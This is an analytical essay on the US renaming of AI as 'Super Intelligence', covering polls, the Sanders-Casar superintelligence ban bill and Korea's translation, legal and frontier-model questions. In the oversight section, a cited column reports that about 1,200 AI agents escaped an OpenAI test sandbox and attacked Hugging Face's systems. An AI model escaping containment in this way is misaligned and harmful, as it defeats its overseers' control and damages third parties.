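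In a YouGov poll from the week of the order, which Lawler cites, 53% said "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% chose "super intelligence". The available figures therefore show that people preferred the old name, but not whether the new one affects them.

Search traffic is even weaker evidence, because people look up a word for many reasons. TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* reported in October that American searches for "super intelligence" had roughly tripled at one point before the excitement settled down. At the end of November, "artificial intelligence" still led in all 50 states, according to a CNN analyst cited in EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026).

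Trump's ratings on AI before and after the order also can't show whether the name changed public opinion, because they can support opposite conclusions. His approval was 25% in Quinnipiac's September poll and 30% in the polling that the CNN analyst used, but his disapproval also rose, from 58% at Quinnipiac to 67% at AP-NORC. Different pollsters get different numbers on the same day, and other news could also have affected the ratings.

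The government's attempt to calm people by calling AI "super intelligence" could backfire. In an older YouGov survey of 1,118 American voters, described in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% wanted regulation to stop anyone from ever achieving superintelligent AI.

### Losing the name for a more dangerous machine

Critics' more serious objection is that calling all AI "super intelligence" would make it harder to talk about restricting superintelligence in particular.

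The word was already in use for systems more capable than today's AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its preamble describes superintelligence as systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and distinguishes these from useful AI tools, which the signatories don't want to ban. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The OhmyNews columnist counts about 75,000 signatories and describes them all as experts. Many researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, but any member of the public could sign.

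Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the call in the findings of a March 2026 draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026). On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled it on 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence permanently, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and send violators to prison for up to 20 years.

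The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it if it passed.

Suppose that Congress passed the ban but gave "superintelligence" the meaning that SI has in the US order. A navigation app on a phone would then be illegal:

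1. A driver sets the app an objective, which is to reach the office as soon as possible.
2. The app takes in traffic data, builds a model of the roads from it and predicts how long each route will take.
3. It recommends one of them. The driver follows it, so the recommendation influences a real environment.

That meets the definition, so the app's developers could face 20 years in prison. So could people who write fraud detectors for banks or music recommendations for streaming services. The law would treat all of this software the same as a machine capable of overthrowing the government.

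The reply is short and, as a matter of law, I think no lawyer would have much trouble with it.

The order's definition applies "for purposes of this order, and except where otherwise provided by law", so it doesn't determine what words mean in the bill. The bill uses a different term, "Artificial Superintelligence", and has its own definition, which a court would apply instead of the order's.

The sponsors have narrowed their own definition, though. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to Bostrom's concept, and the best models of 2026 arguably meet it already. By 23 September, the definition in the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation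 to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The choice of definition makes a large difference to what a ban would cover:

| Definition | Navigation app | Best models of late 2026 | Machine far beyond the best humans at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom | No | Probably not | Yes |
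| Sanders and Casar, early summary | No | Probably | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | No | Arguable | Yes |
| US order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The objection therefore fails as a legal argument but still holds as a political one. A petition has no definitions section that a court will enforce, and it depends on readers recognising the word. The word has already caused confusion at least once. In the speech that announced the new name, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as transcribed in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was probably talking about the AI industry in general. Casar replied the next day that experts were warning superintelligence could kill "countless numbers of people" and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Each man's audience could easily miss the sense in which the other was using the word.

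If pollsters repeated the older YouGov question about preventing superintelligent AI, some respondents would now think it was about chatbots, so the new figure wouldn't be comparable with the old 63%.

People can repair this damage by writing "artificial superintelligence" or by describing the machine they mean, as the Statement's preamble does. The word was also losing its precision before Trump adopted it, since Meta had long used "superintelligence" as a brand. The damage is mainly to headlines, slogans and surveys, which have no room for a definition.

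### Responsibility, risk and oversight

The October column in OhmyNews is the fullest Korean argument against the new name. It claims that the change is intended to weaken human control over AI, and rejects the view that it is political theatre like the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico.

The columnist starts with responsibility. "Artificial" conveys that somebody designed the system, trained it and decided where to use it, while "super intelligence" suggests something above humans that nobody made. In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, published in Time magazine, David Litt (2026) similarly argues that the shared language around AI already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice.

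To show how much a word can matter, the columnist describes September's UN talks on autonomous weapons. The American delegation wanted to change "human control and judgment" to "control and human judgment", and the final document adopted the change. The columnist concludes that a mechanical control procedure would now be enough. That conclusion seems too strong, because the new phrase still requires human judgment. But the word "human" no longer applies to "control", and people who draft treaties usually have a reason for moving a word.

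This is the least supported of the column's three arguments. The example shows that wording matters in documents that assign duties, but not that "artificial" had the same effect in the name of a technology. The columnist also cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru on the workers in poorer countries who sort training data for little more than a dollar an hour, and argues that the new name hides them. The old name didn't reveal them either, and Gebru was drawing attention to such workers years before anyone proposed SI. Americans, at least, haven't lost sight of the people involved. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac University, said respondents to the university's poll were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

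The columnist's argument about risk is better. The column points out that "superintelligence" has long been a warning about the moment when people can no longer control the machines. It compares the rename to calling every wind a typhoon, which leaves no name for a real one. Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, whom the column cites, argues that regulation depends on precise definitions, so calling today's commercial AI "super intelligence" only creates misunderstanding. This repeats the political objection from the Sanders-Casar debate and has the same limits. People could still assess AI's risks without the word, just as forecasters could still measure wind speeds without the word "typhoon".

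The column's last argument is about oversight. Many researchers worry that AI systems could reach a point where they improve themselves too quickly for people to intervene. The columnist thinks this is no longer a thought experiment. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The columnist argues that if the government says superintelligence is already here, it will seem pointless to discuss when it should arrive, who should supervise it and who would be responsible.

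The danger described here is serious, but it is only weakly linked to the name. About eight in ten US adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported nine days after the order. Trump also doesn't need a euphemism to avoid regulating AI, because he openly opposes binding rules. On the day of the order, technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety reviews. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was morally binding, according to NOWnews. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, complained that the administration had responded to the companies' own warnings by renaming the technology and leaving them to regulate themselves, but changing the name back would not end that self-regulation.

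## What words does Korea use for AI, and what would changing them involve?

Trump objects that the English word "artificial" sounds fake. Koreans have two everyday names for the technology, the Korean term 인공지능 (*ingong jineung*) and the borrowed abbreviation "AI", and neither sounds fake in that way. To follow the US order, Korea would first have to choose a translation of "Super Intelligence", and every candidate so far has a flaw.

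### The words and their literal meanings

| Korean | Romanised | Literal meaning | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 인공지능 | *ingong jineung* | human-made intelligence | artificial intelligence |
| AI | *ei-ai* | the English letters | artificial intelligence, or avian influenza |
| 초지능 | *chojineung* | beyond-intelligence | superintelligence, the research concept |
| 슈퍼지능 | *syupeo-jineung* | English "super" plus intelligence | Trump's term, in some newspapers |
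| 초거대 AI | *chogeodae AI* | beyond-huge AI | very large AI models |

*Ingong* comes from the Chinese characters for "person" and "work", and its meaning is closer to "man-made" than to "sham". The ordinary Korean word for a satellite is *ingong wiseong*, a "human-made satellite", which doesn't suggest that the satellite is fake. For imitation leather or turf, Koreans usually use a different word, *injo*. *Ingong* isn't always flattering, though, since it also appears in the phrase for artificial sweeteners.

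Some of Trump's wordplay therefore gets lost in Korean. Trump told reporters that artificial intelligence was "like fake news" and that the media would now be "artificial news", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. A late November column, Segye Ilbo's *트럼프의 '슈퍼지능'(SI) 띄우기*, translates the second phrase as *ingong nyuseu*, which in Korean sounds like news made by people. To explain why Trump blamed the Supreme Court for the defeat of "Supreme Intelligence", the column has to print the words "Supreme Court" in English, because the court's Korean name means "great court" while the column's word for "supreme" intelligence means "highest".

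### How newspapers translated the American term

Korean journalists had no official translation to follow, so they chose their own. The daily Seoul Shinmun has used at least two. *美 "AI 국제적 통제 거부" vs EU "위험 관리 나서야"* (Min, 2026) used *chojineung* on 24 September. Twelve days later, another Seoul Shinmun reporter used *syupeo-jineung* in a story on Elon Musk's plan to rename SpaceXAI. The broadcaster SBS also used *syupeo-jineung* in late November. The technology news site ZDNet Korea spelled both English words in Korean letters (*syupeo intelligeonseu*) in a headline on 30 September but had switched to *chojineung* by 28 October.

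*Chojineung* is the most natural translation of "super intelligence" and the most confusing one, because it doesn't distinguish Trump's term from "superintelligence" in the sense of AI that surpasses humans. Korean has no capital letters to mark the difference, and its spelling rules attach the prefix *cho-* to the noun, so a space can't mark it either. If a ministry announced that it would bring *chojineung* into schools, parents could reasonably wonder whether it meant a homework chatbot or a machine more intelligent than any teacher.

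Careful reporters have to explain that *chojineung* ("super intelligence") already has another meaning. Kim Min-jeong of Newspim wrote that it is normally an academic term for future AI beyond human intelligence. ZDNet Korea quoted Geoffrey Hinton's complaint that Trump had taken a technical term with a very clear meaning and used it for something else.

Spelling out the English doesn't solve the problem either, because *Syupeo intelligeonseu* is the Korean title of Nick Bostrom's book. That leaves *syupeo-jineung*, which has little history and so causes the least confusion. (On its own, *syupeo* usually means a neighbourhood grocery shop, but Koreans manage perfectly well with *syupeo-keompyuteo* for "supercomputer".)

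Korean translations of the names of American institutions that use the term are no more settled. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on the technology, including its dealings with consumer groups, religious organisations and companies. The English word "force" can mean a task force or a military unit, but a Korean translator has to choose between them. The October column in OhmyNews used *chujindan*, roughly a task force for promoting something, while a later report on the same site, *트럼프 "AI 용어 금지하겠다"... WSJ 겨냥 "SI로 불러라"*, used *budae*, which normally means a military unit.

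An earlier Korean name for AI also included "super". In 2023, systems like ChatGPT were commonly called *chogeodae AI*, which a National Assembly Library fact book explained as AI trained on vast amounts of data that can handle more complex and varied tasks than older AI. The prefix *cho-* ("super") refers to the model's size and doesn't imply that the model is smarter than people. The usual English translation is "hyperscale AI". An official Korean document that used "Super AI" in English would be a precedent for adopting Trump's term, but none has surfaced.

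### Abbreviations that are already taken

Korea could avoid the translation problem by writing only "SI", much as people now write only "AI". But "AI" is already ambiguous because it also stands for avian influenza, so a winter headline about the spread of AI may refer to bird flu. A language column in the Korea Economic Daily suggests that this ambiguity is one reason why *ingong jineung* remains about as common as "AI". Another reason it gives is that Korean newspapers write the Korean name of a thing before its foreign abbreviation, as they do with FIFA.

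"SI" would avoid the confusion with avian influenza, but Korean businesses already use it for system integration, the trade of building and running a client's computer systems from hardware and software made by many suppliers. In May 2024 the JoongAng Ilbo, a daily, reported that "the three SI companies", Samsung SDS, LG CNS and SK C&C, were earning a growing share of their sales from new AI businesses. If Korea adopted the American term, "SI" would mean both system integration and the AI businesses these companies were moving into.

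Such companies also build systems for the government, so the confusion would extend to public contracts. A ministry that invites bids for an "SI project" today wants a computer system, which may or may not include AI. If "SI" also came to mean "super intelligence", bidders would have to read further to find out which kind of SI the ministry wanted.

In the Korean military, "SI" also stands for "special intelligence", mostly intercepted communications. Politicians argued in 2022 about whether to release some of it after North Korean soldiers killed a South Korean fisheries official at sea. In the spring of 2009, Korean newspapers briefly used "SI" for swine influenza, much as "AI" is also used for avian influenza.

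The change is still possible, since Koreans have lived with two meanings of "AI" for years and context usually shows which one a writer means. "SI" would be more confusing because it also stands for system integration, and its two meanings belong to the same industry and often to the same sentence. The Korea Economic Daily's column lists brevity and international use as the strengths of English abbreviations. "SI" is as brief as "AI", but a foreign reader is much less likely to know that it means artificial intelligence.

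### The definition in Korean law

Korea's main AI law, the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 2 defines artificial intelligence as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities". These abilities include learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language. The quoted wording is from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

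The US statute behind Trump's order defines AI by what a machine-based system does, without using human intelligence as the model. The Korean act defines an "AI system" in a similar way, as one that infers results such as predictions and recommendations "with various levels of autonomy and adaptability". But it also requires the system to be based on artificial intelligence, which the act defines separately by reference to human abilities.

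This makes a simple relabelling more awkward in Korea than in the United States. The US order gave the old definition a new name, which was odd but not contradictory. If Korean legislators did the same with *chojineung*, article 2 would define "beyond-intelligence" as the electronic implementation of *human* intellectual abilities. They would have to rewrite the definition or accept the contradiction.

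Legislators might also hesitate to reopen article 2 to change the name, because other people want to change what it covers. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, urged the National Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system to systems that create new problems for regulators. Even a bill that replaced only one noun would let anyone with a view on the law's scope press for amendments.

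### The names of state bodies, and a list of database terms

In the Ministry of Science and ICT's current English text of the act (2026), 27 of the 46 article titles contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Several of these articles set up or provide for institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, the AI Policy Center and the president's council on AI strategy.

The council has already changed its name once, which shows some of the work involved. Article 7 of the act as first enacted (2025) provided for a National Artificial Intelligence Committee, but the government added the word "strategy" to the name when it launched the body on 8 September 2025, before the act was in force. The National Assembly then had to amend the act to match. The amending act came out on 20 January 2026. The framework act took effect two days later, and Asia Business Daily reported that the restructuring of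 the committee took effect with it. The government could start using the new name quickly, but updating the law took more than four months, even though there was little objection to the added word.

English names are easier to change. The bilingual text of the amended act (2026) calls the body the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy", although the Korean name doesn't include "presidential". English translations of Korean statutes have no legal force, so officials could write "Super Intelligence" in English and leave the Korean alone. That would be the easiest way to adopt Trump's term, but the same law would then seem to regulate different things in Korean and English.

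Korea also standardizes the words in its government databases. Since 2020 the interior ministry has kept a list of standard terms for public data, which sets the Korean name, the English name and the data format for each item that agencies record. ZDNet Korea reported that by late 2025 the list had 13,159 terms, including 4,132 added that year after consultation with 21 ministries. For example, some agencies had used different words for the volume of water in a reservoir, and the list now sets one term for all of them to use.

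It isn't clear whether *ingong jineung* is on the list. If it is, the science ministry couldn't replace it alone, because the interior ministry runs the list. If it isn't, a change of name could still create the problem the list is supposed to prevent. Some agencies would label a column "AI" and others "SI", and a program that combined their records would treat the two labels as different things until someone linked them.

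### The rules for official Korean

The Framework Act on Korean Language requires public bodies to write official documents in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, using words that ordinary people can easily understand. They may add foreign letters in brackets where the meaning would otherwise be unclear, or where a technical term or newly coined word is unfamiliar. Strictly, an official should therefore write 인공지능(AI), with the Korean first.

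In practice, officials routinely write "AI". The government's AI action plan of February 2026 uses *ingong jineung* in its official title but "AI" throughout the text. Nine of its twelve policy areas have "AI" in their names, such as the "AI expressway", and the other three have "AX", short for AI transformation. The language act has no penalty for this, so it works more as a standard than as a prohibition. A ministry that wrote "SI" would break the rule no more than it does now by writing "AI".

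A ministry that wants to standardise a new Korean technical term submits it to its own terminology committee and then to a language council under the culture ministry. If the council approves, the ministry publishes the term in an official notice. *Syupeo-jineung* would be a poor candidate, since half of it is English and Korean already has a good term for the technology.

Changing the term would also be badly timed. President Lee Jae-myung has complained about the use of foreign words where good Korean ones exist, especially in the public sector, according to the Korea Economic Daily's column. The Korean translation, *chojineung*, would suit his taste, but readers would confuse it with the research concept. The clearer translation is the kind of foreign word he had told officials to avoid.

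### What the ministry could change by itself

The ministry gave no legal reason for its position, and The Korea Times mentions no statute or language rule. The official may not have had any of this in mind. The rest of this section analyzes what a change would take, not why the ministry hadn't considered one.

Bae could start tomorrow by instructing ministry staff to write *syupeo-jineung* (SI) in press releases, speeches, policy papers and on the ministry's website, and "Super Intelligence" in English. That would cover much of what the US order covers, since the order doesn't change statutes either. So the law was not a major obstacle to the modest change the reporter seems to have asked about.

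Those documents would cause confusion when they had to refer to the law. A company might make software that helps doctors read scans, and the act treats some medical devices as "high-impact AI" (고영향 인공지능), which brings extra duties. The ministry could use the new name in a press release about the rules, but its legal decision on the company's software would have to use the old one, since the duties attach to that term. If the company's lawyer read about "high-impact SI" in the press release, they would not find the term in the statute.

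| What would change | Who decides | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases, speeches, website text | The ministry | An internal instruction |
| A standard Korean technical term | The ministry, after review by a language council | An official notice |
| The standard terms for public data | The interior ministry | A revision of the list |
| The name of the ministry's AI policy office | The cabinet | A presidential decree |
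| The act's title, its definitions and the bodies it names | The National Assembly | An amending act |

The cabinet can also amend the act's enforcement decree, the more detailed regulation that the ministry drafts. But a decree has to carry out the act as legislators wrote it, so it can't rename the regulated technology. Other statutes mention artificial intelligence too, and legislators would have to decide whether to change those at the same time. The drafting would be fairly easy, because Korean bills often list matching changes to other laws, for instance when a ministry is renamed. Finding a majority that wanted the change would be harder.

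An internal instruction also wouldn't bind the rest of the government. The president's office has a senior secretary for AI, and the ministries have chief AI officers who meet in their own council. If only the science ministry changed its wording, the officers would still have "AI" in their titles while the ministry used "SI" when writing to them.

### Names that had only just acquired "AI"

Many Korean organisations had recently added "artificial intelligence" to their names. KOSA, the software industry's statutory association, did so in May 2025, its first name change in 37 years. Associations for commercial software and cloud computing followed that December, two days apart, according to ZDNet Korea's *"KOSA 따라 이름 바꾼다"…AI 협회 전면화 시대, 옥석 가리기 본격화*. One industry source told the site that people now believed the term brought influence over policy. These groups wouldn't have to follow a ministry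 instruction to use a new term, but they would have to decide whether to change their names again.

When Bae became deputy prime minister on 1 October 2025, officials at the Ministry of Science and ICT were discussing how people should address him in his new post. The formal title, "Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Science and ICT", doesn't mention AI. A senior official said the prevailing view in the ministry was that the title should mention AI, and the ministry was considering "Deputy Prime Minister for Science, Technology, and AI" (Asia Business Daily, 2025). The ministry also expanded its AI division into an Artificial Intelligence Policy Office.

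The officials were partly concerned with status. The post had returned after 17 years largely because of AI, and they wanted the title to reflect that. To make the wording standard, the ministry expected to consult the presidential office, the interior ministry and other agencies.

The ministry's answer in October 2026 is hard to attribute to indifference about names, because its officials had cared quite a lot about one a year earlier, when it gave the ministry credit for a subject it wanted to lead. Trump's term offered no such advantage, and adopting it would have meant giving up "AI", which the ministry had wanted in the minister's title.

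The title may never have changed. A year after the discussion, The Korea Times still used "Deputy Prime Minister and Science Minister", but newspapers often shorten titles, so this doesn't settle what the ministry decided.

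## Why does Korea's minister cite superintelligence while his ministry keeps the term AI?

Bae Kyung-hoon uses "superintelligence" to mean a level of ability that AI might reach. This is compatible with the position of the ministry official who spoke to The Korea Times on 6 October, who was answering a question about a name. Similarly, a defence minister can cite other countries' hypersonic missiles when asking for money without wanting to rename the missile command.

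The connection between superintelligence and the project Bae was defending is less clear. Judging by the dates, Anthropic's model Mythos seems to have prompted the project instead.

### Bae's answers on 6 and 23 October

At the first hearing, Bae told Park Jeong-ha that the American announcement of superintelligence had changed the goal. He meant the goal the ministry had set in 2025 for its foundation model project. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other products build on. According to Lee Kyung-tae, Bae said plans were now taking shape for frontier models several times beyond that target.

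Lee's summary doesn't specify whether those plans were American or Korean. Either way, Bae was talking about ability rather than the name, since he described something several times beyond a target.

Bae gave two other reasons in the same answer: Korea wanted AI that could work on problems humanity hasn't been able to solve, and it needed better defences against hacking. His remark on 23 October about responding to the superintelligence that the United States and China were discussing was also about what the machines could do. In Lee Kyung-tae's account, it followed a comparison of how large the two projects' models would be.

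The American announcement is a weak basis for a claim about ability, because Trump's order changed a label and set no goal for how capable any system should become. If Bae meant the order, the minister mistook a change of name for a technical advance, which is easy to do when the new name suggests greater ability. Bae may instead have meant American companies' plans, which had moved beyond what Korea was aiming for in 2025.

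### Two projects side by side

The ministry launched the foundation model project in June 2025 as a contest. Korean companies build their own models, the ministry lends them chips and data, and judges eliminate teams in rounds. Three teams remain: SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage. The third round runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to choose the final two in mid-February and support them through 2027, according to Lee Na-yeon (이나연, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

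The frontier AI project is much larger, and the state would buy shares in whoever builds the model.

| | Foundation model project | Frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Models for public services and industry | A top-level model as a national strategic asset, including for cyber defence |
| Model size | 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters | 2 trillion to about 10 trillion parameters |
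| Chips | About 1,000 per company | More than 10,000 |
| State funding | Support in kind, mainly the use of chips | About 4.7 trillion won in return for shares |
| Private funding | No matching investment | Companies must add their own money |
| Who takes part | Two finalists from the contest | Chosen through a new open call |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its parameters, and estimates the likelihood of each possible next word fragment. During training, a computer compares that prediction with the fragment that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of fragments.

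More parameters allow a model to hold more patterns, but they also cost more. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so developers have to spread a large model over many chips. The arithmetic grows too. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, needs roughly ten times as many calculations, which is about the ratio between 1,000 chips and 10,000. (The real difference in computing power would be bigger, because the new chips would be a later generation.)

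By Bae's figures, the frontier model would be at least twice the size of the largest foundation model and up to about 33 times the size of the smallest. This fits "several times", but size is only a rough guide to ability. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text, and ability also depends heavily on the quality of the training data.

The difference in purpose seems real, and the best evidence is the contest's second round. Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 employees, scored highest of the four teams on a model performance index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but the judges eliminated it. They probably would have kept Motif if the ministry had only wanted the most capable model. *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (Kim, 2026) reproduces an interview session in which Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that the index counted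 for only 25 of 100 points and that Motif had done worse on usability.

### Targets that nearly overlap

The two projects' targets are much closer than their budgets. The foundation model project aims for at least 95% of the performance of the world's latest models, defined as those released in the previous six months. That target rises whenever someone releases a better model, so even if American systems improved several times over, Korea wouldn't need a new project to raise it. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that critics in the industry had asked how a frontier project would differ from one that already aimed for 95% of frontier performance.

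The ministry says the old method couldn't reach the target. Ryu told reporters on 2 October that the ministry had asked companies and experts whether giving more chips to competing teams would close the gap, and that they agreed concentrating the resources in one place would be better. About ten experts from major AI companies took part in those discussions in May and June.

But the frontier project's target is modest. Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for equality with rich American companies, but thought Korea could come close to China's best models, including the open ones. An Se-jun (안세준, 2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, prints the exchange in full. An open model, or open-weight model, has parameters that its developer publishes, so anyone with enough chips can run it. The best open models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American systems.

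Four days later, Bae told legislators that the third round of the *foundation* model project was meant to produce a model close to the level of the world's open-weight models. So the cheaper project's next target and the 4.7-trillion-won project's target sound fairly similar, though the ministry may mean different open models for each. Ryu said the ministry was working with experts on a concrete goal to replace the "vague" 95%. Until it publishes one, outsiders can't tell how far apart the two projects are.

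Korea's minister cites superintelligence, a machine that would far exceed the best human minds, but neither target is superintelligence. The vice minister plans for a model that would roughly match the ones Chinese companies release for free. That plan is sensible given Korea's budget, but it implies that "responding to" superintelligence means something less than building it.

### What the money buys, and what 30% would mean

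The budget proposal of 1 September divides the money into three parts, which Seo Hyo-bin (서효빈, 2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, sets out:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, its newest generation
- 800 billion won for high-quality training data, about a trillion word fragments of it
- 25 billion won for talent

These add up to 4.675 trillion won, which most reports round to 4.7 trillion. The chips account for 82% of the total, at about 385 million won each. The talent budget is about 0.5%. It is meant to attract 20 leading researchers from abroad, according to *국가대표 AI '투트랙' 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (Cho Jung-heon, 조중헌, 2026).

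This balance is odd because Bae said at the second hearing that resources were only one of several conditions for producing a model on the level of Mythos. He was answering Han Jun-ho of the Democratic Party, who had asked whether enough resources would produce one, and he added that Mythos's strengths lay in coding and reasoning. The state would still spend most of its money on resources, although the 25 billion won isn't the whole budget for people, since the companies would pay most of their own researchers.

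Park's figure of 16 trillion won comes from a simple calculation. If 4.7 trillion won buys the state 30% of a company, then

- the whole company is worth 4.7 ÷ 0.30, or about 15.7 trillion won
- the other investors have to provide 15.7 − 4.7, or about 11 trillion won
- each won from the state needs about 2.3 won from somebody else.

The calculation assumes that everyone pays cash at the same price per share. If a partner contributed chips it already owned, or an existing model, the company would need to raise less than 11 trillion won.

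The 30% figure is also uncertain. Ryu has spoken of about 5 trillion won from the government and a "corresponding" private investment, and Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, writes that companies will have to match the state's money. If they must match it won for won, the total is 9.4 trillion and the state owns half. Private investors would then carry less of the burden than in the company Park described, and the government would have much more control. When Kim Sun-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party asked on 23 October how large the public stake would be, Bae said the ministry had decided only that it would invest by buying shares.

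### Mythos came first

In April 2026, Mythos found old security flaws in widely used software without human guidance. Koreans soon called the resulting fear of AI hacking the "Mythos shock". Bae told the committee that the ministry had then looked at whether Korea could obtain AI good enough to defend against such attacks, and concluded that the foundation model project wouldn't produce it.

The order of events rules out the American renaming as the cause of the frontier project:

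- **April.** The Mythos shock. Bae dates the start of the project to this month.
- **May.** The ministry begins discussing money with the budget authorities. On 29 May, Bae tells reporters it is time for Korea to attempt frontier models.
- **20 July.** Bae publicly asks for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, at about 3.5 trillion won.
- **1 September.** The cabinet approves a budget proposal containing the 4.7 trillion won.
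- **29 September.** Trump signs the order on Super Intelligence.
- **6 October.** Bae cites superintelligence at the audit.

Trump signed exactly four weeks after the amount became public, so his signing can't have started the project, and it apparently didn't change the project's size.

Evidence from May and July also supports the account of April that Bae gave under questioning in October. Money Today, reporting on the May press conference, explained that Korea lacked the chips to compete with models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, Bae pointed out that Washington had issued export-control instructions for Mythos. According to Asia Today, he expected more countries to restrict exports of their best models and thought Chinese developers might stop publishing theirs.

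Bae has argued more vividly about dependence on foreign AI than about superintelligence. He told reporters at the same event that "frontier models" were becoming strategic assets that states wanted to control directly, almost like nuclear weapons. OhmyNews quotes him asking whether Koreans could go on using a foreign AI service if it suddenly stopped, or if its price rose 20 or 100 times.

The research idea of superintelligence may have played some part from the start, since Bae talked about preparing for it in May. But the reasons he gave in the spring and summer were mostly hacking, chips and export controls. By October, "superintelligence" was in the news every day and every legislator had heard of it, so the word was a convenient, though not very accurate, short explanation of what had changed since 2025.

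### Who decided on the project

Park's most persistent complaint was that nobody could trace the decision. Bae answered on 6 October that he had made the proposal himself and that the ministry had discussed it with the presidential office and the budget authorities. Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*, reported that some meetings had no minutes yet because the project was still at the idea-gathering stage.

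The answer didn't satisfy Park, who went further on Facebook on the morning of the second hearing. According to *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문"* by Song Gi-uk (송기욱), Park alleged that the ministry had obtained the money in May with a three-page explanation, that an official had drafted a proposal and thrown it away after reporting on it, and that a subordinate agency had already assigned staff to the project. The government only created the fund in August, so it is unclear how the ministry could have secured money from it in May.

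The budget timetable explains part of this. Korean ministries have to send their budget requests for the following year to the budget authorities by the end of May, so a request on 29 May came just before the deadline, and the government could have chosen the fund to pay for it later. Park also asked how a budget could exist in May if Bae formally reported the project to the president at a meeting in July. The timetable helps answer this too, because a request made in May isn't yet an approved budget.

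The complaint about records is stronger. Bae said the ministry had handed over everything it had formally recorded, but conceded that some discussions had been "very casual". Legislators could look at the May draft but not keep a copy, because the budget authorities objected that nobody had ever given such a document to the National Assembly. Lee Kyung-tae reports that questioning about the project continued through the morning and afternoon sessions. A month of preparation, partly in unrecorded meetings, is very little for a commitment of this size. Bae argued that the ministry wasn't starting from nothing, because the project extends the foundation model contest.

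### The charge of favouritism

Park called the project an "AI Daejang-dong", after a housing development near Seoul where a few private investors made enormous profits from a partnership with the city of Seongnam. President Lee Jae-myung was Seongnam's mayor at the time and denies wrongdoing. The comparison is a political attack, but it also describes a specific risk that public money goes into a jointly owned company and private partners collect most of the gains.

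Bae replied that the ministry had changed the project to avoid favouritism. It first planned to give the work to the two finalists of the foundation model contest, but then realised that companies that had competed for about 1,000 chips would get to use more than 10,000. Kim Beom-ju (김범주, 2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "독파모와 프론티어 AI, 별개 사업 아냐"…'AI 대장동' 정면 반박*, quotes Bae as saying that this would have raised the issue of concentrating support on particular firms. So the ministry decided on a new open call. During talks with the budget authorities, it also replaced the planned grant with an investment in shares.

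Shares have an advantage over a grant because the public owns part of the company if it succeeds. The government presented the change in those terms when it published the budget, as Kim Hyun-gu (김현구), in *[2027 예산안] AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은*, reported. An open call is also fairer than a private arrangement. But neither settles Park's worry, because the project's purpose is to concentrate resources, and the winner will have 10,000 of the state's chips that its competitors won't.

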